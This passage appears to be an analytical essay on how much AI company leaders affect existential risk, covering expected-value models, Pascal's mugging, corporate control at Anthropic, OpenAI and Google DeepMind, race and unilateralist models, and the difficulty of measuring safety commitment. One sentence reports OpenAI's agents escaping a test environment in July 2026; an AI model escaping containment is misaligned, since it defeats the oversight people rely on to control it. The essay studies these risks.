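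Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, but in 33% of the simulations it was zero. In an article for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026), Jones said he couldn't give the exact figure but it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He puts the minimum for the United States at about 1% of output, or more than $310 billion a year.

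The zeros are as important as the average. In Jones's model, a country should spend nothing if

effectiveness × years × value of the lives at stake < 1.

Effectiveness here means the share of the preventable risk that a year's output would remove. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% instead of 1%, the product is 0.3 and the best amount to spend is zero, even though everyone's life is still at stake. So Jones's method doesn't justify unlimited spending on a risk just because it involves extinction.

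*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a more extreme result. Even at the lowest risk estimates among AI experts, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid extinction. But that calculation assumes the spending removes the risk completely, which no real programme could be sure to do.

The economist Danial Lashkari raised several doubts about Jones's paper in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. The effects of spending on AI safety are less clear than the effects of spending were during the pandemic. The best-known survey of AI researchers' risk estimates may reflect how its questions were framed. Jones also treats safety spending as separate from the pace of AI development, although most proposals for reducing the risk would affect both. The last doubt is especially relevant to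 company leaders, whose main safety decisions are often about whether to delay something.

Jones's value of life can still give a rough idea of what a careful leader is worth. After both discounts, choosing Erin over Felix lowers each person's risk of death by about 0.15 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that is worth about $14,600 to each American. If the risks per release were a thousand times smaller, the choice would be worth about $15 to each.

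### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying small probabilities by huge stakes can also justify absurd decisions. In Bostrom's *Pascal’s mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a one-in-10-quadrillion chance that the mugger will do this. The expected gain is 100 happy days, and the money in the wallet is worth only one happy day, so Pascal hands it over. In Balfour's *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger does the same with research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential.

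The relevant probability is the chance that the choice makes a difference, which can be tiny even if the chance of an AI disaster isn't. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues that the bar for taking a risk seriously should be lower when the possible disaster is bigger, correctly says that claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". This is a common reply to the objection, but it doesn't fully answer it. If a mugger offered to use magic to prevent a war that had a 50% chance of breaking out, the 50% wouldn't make his magic any more believable.

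In the worked example, that probability is about 1 in 690 for a board choosing between Erin and Felix. This is about 15 trillion times the probability Pascal assigned to the mugger's promise. An engineer deciding which of them to work for has much less influence. If the engineer has a one-in-a-million chance of determining who ends up in charge, the probability of making a difference is 1 in 690 million. The expected benefit is still 12 lives, but it is more understandable if the engineer doesn't want to base a career on such a small chance.

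Some philosophers, including Bradley Monton in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argue that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. But it is hard to choose the threshold. According to a summary of Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000 and Condorcet 1 in 144,768. Kosonen estimates that $1 billion spent on AI safety would reduce the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. A reduction of that size would count under Condorcet's threshold but not under Buffon's.

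The answer also depends on how people group their decisions. After both discounts, the difference between Erin and Felix on a single release is about 1 in 13,000, which is small enough to ignore under Buffon's rule. Over 20 releases it is 1 in 690, which is large enough to count. A board that applied the rule to each release separately could therefore ignore the risk all 20 times, even though it would take the risk seriously if it considered the releases together. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of such a rule has serious problems, because it either still lets tiny probabilities dominate in some cases or leads to circular preferences.

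*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows that every way of weighing tiny probabilities against enormous values has implausible consequences. In its example, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years with a 99.9% chance of working, and the man accepts. The devil then keeps offering tickets for ten times as many years, each 0.1% less likely to work than the last. Each trade looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the man dies. To avoid this, he must at some point refuse a vastly better prize because of a tiny increase in risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

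Every theory has trouble with extreme cases, so Pascal's mugging is a weak reason to reject expected value at odds of 1 in 690. It is a better reason to distrust arguments that work only because the stakes are astronomical.

### False precision

Polborn calls the idea that anyone could measure the risk as finely as Compton's limit of three in a million "pure fantasy". In any one simulation of the explosion, the atmosphere either ignites or doesn't, so the uncertainty was about whether the physicists had chosen the right model. Bomb designers sometimes chose wrong ones. An early hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times its calculated force because its designers had thought one of its ingredients was nearly inert. Polborn suggests that about 1% might have been a more realistic estimate of the risk of igniting the atmosphere, more than 3,000 times Compton's limit.

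The figure of 12 million expected deaths deserves the same suspicion. Setting every input in the earlier table except the death toll to its low value gives 41 deaths, and setting the same inputs to their high values gives 790 million. Quoting 12 million as an estimate of what a careful leader is worth would be a mistake.

But people still have to choose, and refusing to estimate a probability doesn't make it zero. *Big Bang, Low Bar* gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers were right to warn against the launch even though they had no large statistical trials to go on. Weitzman similarly says that nobody could calculate the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, but people were right to worry about it.

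The formula is safer to use when working backwards from a decision. Suppose a board expects Erin's caution to cost the company $5 billion. At $10 million per life, her caution is worth that much if it saves 500 lives in expectation, so she needs to reduce the chance of extinction by only about 1 in 16 million. It is easy to believe that she would, or that she would raise it by the same amount in some way the board hasn't thought of, and no evidence about leaders is good enough to tell which. The calculation is more useful when the break-even point is around 1 in 1,000, because people can at least argue about whether a leader would change the risk by that much.

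### When the safer leader may be more dangerous

The leader who looks safer may actually be the more dangerous one. Let q be the probability that the leader who looks safer really is, and let D be the expected number of lives saved by choosing correctly. If a wrong choice costs as many lives as a right one saves, the expected value of choosing the leader who looks safer is

qD − (1 − q)D = (2q − 1)D.

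Here D is 40 million, the gap between Erin and Felix before the reliability discount. Mistakes caused by a noisy score already lower q, so applying the discount as well would count them twice. If q is 0.9, the choice saves 32 million expected lives, and if q is 0.6, it saves 8 million. At 0.5 it saves none. At 0.4 it loses 8 million, and people would do better to support the leader who looks more reckless. Huge stakes don't make the choice worthwhile when q is 0.5, because they multiply the harm as much as the benefit.

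Several things could make q low. A cautious leader might fall behind a rival who takes more risks. Safety research might make models more capable, and so lead to dangerous ones sooner. A leader who looks careful might simply be better at public relations.

Caution can also cause deaths by delaying AI's benefits. Jones notes that in his earlier work, fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI reduced mortality. Suppose AI medicine would save 5 million lives a year and Erin's caution delays it by three years. The delay would cause 15 million deaths, while choosing Erin over Felix would prevent 159 million expected deaths before any discounts. (The discounts apply to both figures, since a rival might also supply the medicine.) Erin is still the better choice by a wide margin. If the risks were a tenth as large, her caution would prevent about 16 million expected deaths and the delay would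 still cause 15 million, so she and Felix would be almost equally good choices.

The formula also assumes that a right choice does as much good as a wrong one does harm. If the harm were twice the good, the break-even value of q would rise from one-half to two-thirds.

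## Whether the person in charge changes the outcome

The example of Erin and Felix used an assumed 25% chance that their company's choices would be decisive. The real figure depends on how much control a leader has over the company, and on how much one company can affect the outcome when several others are building similar models.

### Who can stop a release

Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of the votes at Meta while owning less than 15% of the shares, according to Weinberg, who covers AI for The Information. Elon Musk has similar power over xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. SpaceX gave him supervoting shares before it went public in June 2026. The other shareholders couldn't outvote either man if he wanted to cancel a dangerous model or release one.

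Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* explains that a majority of the seven decides how to use it, so Dario Amodei needs three of the others to agree with him. If there is no majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders start to lose this power only when fewer than three of them have remained for 90 days. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that Anthropic takes the share back 450 days after that.

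The Long-Term Benefit Trust has a share of its own that lets it choose four of Anthropic's seven directors. Its trustees own no Anthropic stock. The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it can appoint directors who might. However, Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor quoted in The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), said that a committee controlled by the founders can help overrule one of the four appointments. Without that seat, the trust would be sure of only three directors, one short of a majority.

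The founders can also abolish the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders backs them, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita, also of Harvard Law School, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model. The employees would have a lot to lose from a delay. NPR puts their combined equity at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each.

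The trustees may not want such a fight. In October they were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty. This looks to thezvi like a body for good governance in general, not for AI safety. Trustees with these backgrounds could probably recognise a dishonest chief executive, but they might well defer to an honest one about whether a model is dangerous.

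It isn't clear who at Anthropic has the final say on an individual release. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board.

OpenAI's rules are clearer. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, but Altman, or someone he designates, can override it and decide the model is safe enough to release. The nonprofit foundation that controls the company has a Safety and Security Committee that can overrule Altman. Under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, has no seat on the commercial board, but many of the foundation's other directors do. Ellen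 Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with such a company "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

Nobody outside Google seems to know who could halt a model at Google DeepMind. Hassabis answers to Sundar Pichai, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held most of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent. DeepMind spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had refused. If Hassabis wanted to stop a model and Pichai wanted to sell it, Pichai would presumably win.

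These rules describe formal power, and actual power can be quite different. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its formal right to fire Altman, but he was back five days later. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes his return to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable shares. Investors and staff wanted Altman to stay, but the same groups might oppose a chief executive who shut down the company's best model for a year.

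### Leaders who died and managers who moved

It is hard to tell from ordinary history whether leaders matter, because countries and companies tend to change leaders when things are already changing. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) avoided this problem by studying national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the economy. For the 57 such deaths since the Second World War with usable data, they compared average economic growth in the five years before and after each death.

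Growth changed more around these deaths than between other pairs of five-year periods, which is evidence that leaders make a difference. Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Raising annual growth from 2% to 3.5% would make an economy grow by 41% over ten years instead of 22%.

The effect was strongest among autocrats and was not detected in democracies, so leaders seem to matter most where nobody can overrule them. By that reasoning, Zuckerberg's and Musk's personal judgement should affect outcomes more than Altman's or Hassabis's, with Amodei somewhere in between. The comparison with autocrats is imperfect, though, because a company's engineers and customers can leave for a rival more easily than an autocrat's citizens can.

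In *Managing with Style* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar looked for the same thing in business. They followed slightly more than 500 senior managers who had each worked for at least two large American firms, and asked whether a firm's policies shifted in the same direction wherever a given manager went. Some managers, for example, bought other companies at every firm they joined. Adding the managers' identities to a model that already accounted for lasting differences between firms explained, on average, a little over 4 percentage points more of the variation in firms' policies.

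This effect is modest, and managers may not cause all of it. A board that has already decided to expand will hire someone known for expanding. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, therefore looked at chief executives who left for reasons such as death or illness. Firms' policies changed no more after these departures than they normally do, which suggests boards were responsible for much of what looked like personal style. Founders are different, since no board picked Amodei or Zuckerberg to carry out a plan it already had. But neither study measured safety, and a leader could affect a firm's borrowing without affecting its accident rate.

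### Pressure to meet a forecast

*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, by Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel (2017), did measure safety, by combining injury records from individual American workplaces with stock analysts' profit forecasts. Injury rates were roughly 5% to 15% higher at firms that met or only just beat a forecast than at firms that missed it or beat it comfortably. Firms that only just beat a forecast have often strained to do so, and the firms with higher injury rates also showed signs of heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which includes things like training and maintenance.

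This finding gives only limited support to the idea that circumstances matter more than people. A firm's distance from a forecast does not measure its chief executive's character, but managers at some firms presumably saw that they were about to miss a forecast and accepted the miss, and Caskey and Ozel would have counted those firms in the safer group. The link was weaker where unions were stronger, so outside constraints can protect workers whoever is in charge.

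Anthropic has faced this kind of pressure since its shares began trading in November. The founders have enough votes to stop angry shareholders from replacing them, but those votes don't protect them from a falling share price. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place if the company missed a revenue target. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company would "not bend to either business nor political pressure" in pacing its models. Nobody will know whether the company will keep that promise until pausing a release would mean missing a forecast.

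### Speed against safety

Competitors limit what even a leader with full control of a company can do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) gives a simple model of this problem. Several teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is its capability minus s. The team with the best performance wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

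In the model, how far teams will cut corners depends on their enmity toward rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The team behind can overtake if its safety level is lower than the leader's by slightly more than the lead. Its victory would then be safe with a probability of about s − lead. If it accepts defeat, the outcome is worth s × (1 − enmity) to it. Overtaking is the better choice when

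s − lead > s × (1 − enmity), or s > lead / enmity.

The leader therefore can't raise s above lead / enmity without tempting the other team to overtake. Suppose full precautions would delay the leader by ten months, and it is three months ahead. With an enmity of 1, the leader can raise s to 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, it can raise s to 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%. Doubling the lead to six months while enmity stays at 1 has the same effect.

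This calculation uses the enmity of the team behind, since that team decides whether to overtake. (The original model gives every team the same enmity, but the arithmetic still works if they differ.) So a very careful person in charge of the leading company may achieve little if the person in charge of the second company can't bear to lose.

Extra rivals usually make the race more dangerous because they shrink the leading team's lead over the second. Suppose enmity is 1 and teams' capabilities fall at random within a range as wide as the amount of capability a team gives up by taking full precautions. With n teams, the average gap between first and second is then 1/(n + 1) of that range. The average risk of disaster is 67% with two teams, 83% with five and 90% with nine.

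Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the race often becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), traces this result to two extreme assumptions. One is that the slightest advantage guarantees victory. Real projects also depend on luck, so the draft adds a setting for decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead affects the chance of winning.

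Learning how far apart they are gives rivals less reason to cut corners if the gap is large and more reason if it is small. In a highly decisive race, the added danger when the gap is small outweighs the benefit when it is large, so secrecy is safer. In a less decisive race, openness is often safer. More decisive races are also at least as dangerous as less decisive ones under most of the model's settings, because cutting corners increases the chance of winning by more.

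The other assumption is that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, and found that the risk rises as those precautions matter more. Losers tend to be the weaker teams, which take fewer precautions, and every team is tempted to rely on the others' precautions, as countries rely on each other to cut carbon emissions.

No company seems to have taken a decisive lead in the AI race so far. thezvi writes that Anthropic fell behind in the third quarter of 2026, when OpenAI's Astra impressed customers, and then had the best model again with Opus 5.5. But Anthropic's business plan relies on AI that improves AI, and if that works, a lead of a few weeks could grow until nobody can catch up. The companies also know rather little about each other. Altman told a conference in November that they were in a "race dynamic in the fog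 of war", according to NPR. Publishing measurements of progress, as Anthropic has begun to do, could therefore calm the race or speed it up, depending on how close the companies turn out to be.

### The least cautious company

A catastrophe could happen even without a race between companies. If any one of several companies can cause it by releasing a model, the outcome depends on the company most willing to go ahead. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse. It applies even if every company means well, because each has to estimate whether a release is a good idea, and the one that makes the most optimistic error acts first.

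Suppose a release would do more harm than good, but each company has a 16% chance of mistakenly concluding the opposite. With one company, the chance of a release is 16%. If five companies judge independently, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is 1 − 0.84^5, or 58%. With nine, it is 79%.

If one company's leader were replaced with someone who never makes this mistake, the chance of a harmful release would fall by 16 percentage points with one company, 8 with five and 4 with nine. With nine companies, the other eight all hold back only 25% of the time, which happens to be the chance of being decisive in the example of Erin and Felix. If the companies all make the same mistakes, perhaps because they rely on the same tests, the risk stays at 16% however many there are, but replacing one leader makes no difference because the others would still release the model.

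Which leader improves matters a good deal. Suppose one of five companies has a 40% chance of a harmful release and the other four have 10% each, for a total risk of 61%. Halving the riskiest company's chance lowers the total to 48%, while halving one of the others' chances lowers it only to 58%. Outsiders who spend their time comparing the two most careful leaders may do better to focus on the least careful ones.

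Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position compare evidence before acting, and take into account that others with the same option have held back. Giving every company a veto would create the opposite problem, because good releases would be blocked too often. If each of five companies had an independent 16% chance of wrongly objecting to a good release, at least one would block it 58% of the time.

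### Whether Anthropic makes the race safer

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build frontier models more carefully, and people who share their worry about an AI catastrophe disagree about whether this helped. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent years studying AI risk for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained why he was joining the company. He considers Anthropic good for the world in expectation, though he is less sure than he would like to be.

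He argues that a frontier company can do some useful things better than outsiders can. It can study the strongest models and publish what goes wrong with them, set standards that others copy, and give governments credible warnings. He thinks these benefits outweigh the harm of Anthropic's contribution to the race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he adds that a fair comparison has to include whatever Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

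Carlsmith's support comes with large reservations. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk. In his view, the medical and economic benefits don't justify building superintelligence with today's knowledge, and the only viable excuse is that someone else would build it anyway. He thinks Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would. As a new employee, he has an interest in thinking well of Anthropic, but these reservations suggest he isn't simply promoting it.

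Critics reply that Anthropic's founders helped create the race they now use to justify taking part. Amodei worked on OpenAI's early GPT models, and Carlsmith agrees that Anthropic's researchers played a meaningful role in speeding up AI. The excuse that someone else would build it is also older than Anthropic. In a 2015 email to Musk that came out in Musk's lawsuit, Altman wrote that if AI was going to be built anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That idea led to the founding of OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders later started their own company because they distrusted OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that during Anthropic's share sale, safety advocates published an open letter condemning the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good".

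Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think it matters little who leads an AI company. In the book's online supplement, *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, they write that a plan which fails if a chief executive refuses is "no plan at all". They expect that if Altman tried to close OpenAI, the company and Microsoft would resist and might replace him, and that if he succeeded, a rival would carry on. They want governments to halt the race everywhere. Among the leaders, they prefer Hassabis, though with low confidence, because he has kept his word in their dealings with him.

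Part of the disagreement is about how much Anthropic has sped up AI development and how much the lost time would have reduced the risk. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 20% without Anthropic, and that its research and example lower the risk by 2 percentage points but its competition brings dangerous AI forward by six months. If an extra year of preparation would lower the risk by 2 points, losing six months adds 1 point, and Anthropic does more good than harm. If an extra year would lower it by 6 points, losing six months adds 3, and Anthropic does more harm than good. Nobody has measured any of these numbers, and the benefit of an extra year depends on whether people would use it well.

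Carlsmith and the critics also disagree about how Anthropic would behave if safety became very expensive. Carlsmith himself is wary of any argument that relies on the company accepting crippling losses. Its pause in November is some evidence that it will accept ordinary losses, but its withdrawal of the pause pledge is evidence against this.

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with both mainly about how hard the technical problem is. If a careless company would cause a catastrophe 20% of the time and a careful one 10% of the time, choosing the careful one lowers the risk by 10 percentage points. If the figures are 99% and 98%, it lowers the risk by only one point, and a halt would help far more than any choice of leader. Carlsmith also wants some form of restraint, but he doesn't want to rely entirely on a long global pause, and he thinks companies can help bring about restraint by sharing evidence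 of danger. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the companies to object loudly to any plan that would work.

A global halt would still depend on individuals, because heads of government would have to agree to it and enforce it for years. Jones and Olken's results suggest that it matters who those people are, at least in autocracies.

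## The case that commitment cannot be measured

An AI company's leader could greatly affect the outcome, yet outsiders might be unable to tell a careful leader from a careless one. Five objections to measuring commitment suggest this. They apply to speeches, budgets, pledges, scorecards and staff surveys.

### Imitation pays

Outsiders can't see a leader's motives, and a leader who doesn't care about safety gains by acting like one who does. Costly signals, which are meant to deter imitators by requiring a sacrifice, may fail because, as Patell and Guest point out, an imitator may be willing to sacrifice more than a sincere party. In their example, a country may soon have AI powerful enough to dominate its rivals. Whether the country is peaceful or aggressive, it wants its rivals not to attack in the meantime. An aggressive country also wants the chance to dominate them later, so it gains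 more from their trust.

The same could be true of companies. Suppose public trust brings recruits and lighter regulation, which are worth $2 billion to a chief executive committed to safety. Suppose trust is worth $10 billion to a different chief executive, who also hopes to use the company's technology to gain power. A $5 billion sacrifice made purely to win trust would then be evidence of bad intentions, because it would be worthwhile only for the second executive.

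But a committed leader also cares about safety for its own sake and will make sacrifices that nobody hears about, while an imitator has no reason to. The two should therefore behave differently in decisions they don't expect to become public. If an imitator cuts corners in 10% of those decisions, an auditor who examines 20 of them at random has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of finding at least one where corners were cut. An imitator who expects such audits has to behave well in every decision, so the public gets the precautions it wanted for as long as the imitation lasts.

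Good behavior may not last once the company has technology that makes public trust unnecessary. Patell and Guest discuss escrow for countries, in which a government hands over assets and gets them back only if it keeps its word. A company could deposit $5 billion and lose it if it released a model without the promised tests. The deposit would reveal little about its leaders' motives, but it would give even leaders who only imitate commitment a reason to behave. Patell and Guest warn that the gains from dominance could outweigh any deposit, so escrow is likely to work best before the gains get that large.

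### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops working well once people make it a target. Suppose that differences in commitment contribute a variance of 4 to a safety score and noise contributes 1, so that the score's correlation with commitment is √(4/5), or 0.89. Recruits and regulators then start using the score, and companies hire people to raise it, some far more than others. If this adds a variance of 5 unrelated to commitment, the correlation falls to √(4/10), or 0.63. If the least committed companies try hardest to look good, the correlation could fall to zero.

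Companies already have many easy ways to raise a score. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute made 19 suggestions to individual companies for improving their grades, and 13 of them were at least partly about publishing more or being more transparent.

Danger thresholds can become targets too. According to GovAI, Anthropic argues that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold reached, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic also says it could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. If it had defined them that way, an observer who counted only kept promises would still have given the company full marks.

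However, some targets are worth hitting. Most people who practise for the driving test, for example, learn to drive. The effect of a target depends on the easiest way to raise the score. If a company can do it by writing a document, the score will lose its value, but if the company has to let outside experts test its models before release, the pressure does some good. Evaluators could also follow the example of examiners, who publish the syllabus but not the questions, by announcing which subjects they will grade and choosing the particular decisions at random afterwards. Goodhart's law is a good argument against fixed public checklists but a weaker one against measurement in general.

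### Conduct under the highest stakes

Past conduct may not predict what a leader does when far more is at stake. Imagine that every leader has a breaking point, the largest sacrifice they would make for safety. One who gives up $200 million has a breaking point above $200 million, but the decision that matters most might involve $200 billion. If breaking points follow a power law (a pattern in which larger values become rarer at a steady proportional rate), the chance that this leader would also make a sacrifice of size S is

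P(breaking point > S, given that it is above x) = (x / S)^a,

where x is the sacrifice already made and a is a number that sets how quickly large breaking points become rare. With a at 0.5, the chance is about 3%. With a at 0.1, it is 50%. No leader of an AI company has faced such a choice, so nobody can say which figure is closer.

Leaders' aims may also change. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem, and note that great power is far outside anything officials have experienced. A leader may also leave. If the chance that a leader leaves or changes aims is 10% each year, today's assessment has only a 59% chance of still applying in five years.

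These problems are less serious if the stakes rise in steps. When the next decision involves ten times as much money as the last one, the chance that the leader holds firm is 32% if a is 0.5 and 79% if a is 0.1. Observers who keep watching need to predict only one step at a time, and at each step they learn more about whether the leader has changed. Comparisons between leaders are also more reliable than absolute predictions. If a is 0.5, a leader who has already given up $2 billion has a 10% chance of giving up $200 billion, which is three times the chance for a leader who has given up $200 million.

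This defence fails if the stakes rise suddenly. A company whose AI quickly improves itself could go from ordinary commercial decisions to decisions with enormous stakes within months, before its leaders had made any medium-sized sacrifices that others could observe.

### No catastrophe to check against

Anyone can check a weather forecast against the weather, but AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody can check whether companies with low safety scores are more likely to cause one. A single catastrophe wouldn't be enough evidence, even if people survived to study it. If there were nine companies and their scores were pure noise, the lowest-scoring company would still have a 1 in 9 chance of being responsible.

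Lesser events can substitute for catastrophes as evidence, but only if they have similar causes. Deepwater Horizon's good injury record gave no warning of the explosion, because sprained backs and blowouts mostly have different causes. An AI company's record on offensive chatbots is probably about as uninformative. The escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment in July 2026 is more relevant, since it was a small-scale version of what people fear. So is any release that went ahead over a safety team's objections. But even these events show only which companies take more of the known risks, and a catastrophe could come from a risk nobody has thought of.

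### Motive and competence in one number

Suppose three companies each get marks out of ten for motive and for competence. The first gets 9 and 3, the second 3 and 9, and the third 6 and 6, so all three average 6. But if good precautions require both qualities, it makes more sense to multiply the marks, which gives 27, 27 and 36. The average hides the third company's advantage. It also hides that the first company needs better engineers, while the second needs a new chief executive or a strict regulator.

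This is a reason to publish separate scores when evidence can separate the two qualities, as it sometimes can. If a company ships a model with a dangerous fault, the likely explanation is a lack of competence if none of its staff knew about the fault, but a lack of motive if its leaders had read a report on it the week before. An evaluator therefore needs to know what the leaders knew when they decided to ship it, and scorecards based on published documents rarely show this.

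### Construct validity

Psychologists have long faced the same difficulty, because they cannot observe anxiety or intelligence directly. The simplest way to validate a test is to compare its scores with an independent criterion. An air force, for example, can compare recruits' scores on an aptitude test with how well they later fly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addressed the harder case where no adequate criterion exists.

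Their solution was to state a theory of the hidden trait, work out what it predicts about observable things, and check those predictions. For example, patients should score higher on an anxiety test while awaiting surgery than while on holiday. Their scores should also roughly agree with friends' ratings and fall after they take a calming drug. If several such predictions come true, both the test and the theory gain support. This web of relationships is usually called a nomological network, from a Greek word for "lawful" (Trochim, *The Nomological Network*).

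A theory of commitment to safety also predicts that more committed companies will turn down fewer of their safety teams' requests, keep their pledges longer when a rival is close behind, and have safety staff who trust management more. A company's commitment score should also reflect more than its revenue, or it might only measure whether the company can afford a large policy department.

This method does not guarantee success. Cronbach and Meehl acknowledged that when a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or how researchers ran the study. Defenders of a bad test can therefore always blame something else. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that the validity of many popular measures is unknown. AI scorecards are much newer than those measures, and nobody has tested them in this way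 either.

### Whether the proxies are independent

Agreement between proxies is good evidence only if they don't share the same errors. Ten newspapers that reprint one mistaken wire report are no better than one newspaper. If k proxies are equally accurate and the correlation between any two proxies' errors is r, together they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent proxies. Four scorecards whose errors correlate at 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, they are worth 2.5.

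The correlation is probably high for AI companies because much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. The scores from Wang and colleagues, the Stanford index and Anthropic's figure for safety compute all depend on what companies disclose, and so does much of the evidence behind the Future of Life Institute's grades. A company that is unusually good at describing its precautions will do well on all of these, however good or bad the precautions are.

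Court testimony, leaked documents and staff accounts are more independent of the companies, and they agree less closely with the scorecards. Anthropic comes first in most rankings, for example, but its leaked draft bill disappointed many safety advocates, and the head of its alignment science work says the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. People who leak documents or sue companies often have grievances, so this evidence is biased too. But companies and their critics have opposite biases, so a fact that both report is more convincing than one that appears in two company documents.

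### Did the 2025 scores predict conduct in 2026?

The Future of Life Institute's scores allow a small test of whether they predict what companies do. If the scores measure commitment, companies with higher scores in 2025 should have been less likely to weaken their pause pledges in 2026. The table compares the scores in the institute's July and December 2025 editions with what had happened to the pledges by June 2026.

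| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | Pause pledge by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | Dropped in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | Loosened in April 2025, before either score |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | Voided, according to the institute's reviewers |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | No binding pledge; framework unchanged since August 2025 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | Weakened, according to the reviewers |
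| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | No published framework |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | No published framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.98 | No published framework |

Only four companies had a pledge they could weaken, and all four weakened it, including the three with the highest scores. This doesn't show that higher scores predict retreat, because the companies without a pledge had nothing to retreat from, and the four with one did not differ in outcome.

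The dates weaken the test further. OpenAI's change came before either score, so it can't count as something the scores failed to predict. Google DeepMind's change may have come before the December score. Google DeepMind (2025) describes revisions to its framework in September 2025 and April 2026, and the reviewers didn't say which version voided the commitments.

Judges also disagree about what counts as a retreat. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, rates the April revision an improvement overall because it tracks less extreme risks and raises the standard of security against misuse. The analysis also calls the new section on governance thin. The newsletter and the institute's reviewers could both be right, since they assessed different parts of the document. But if the revision counts as an improvement, Google DeepMind behaved better than Anthropic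 despite its lower score, and if it counts as a retreat, neither company behaved better than the other.

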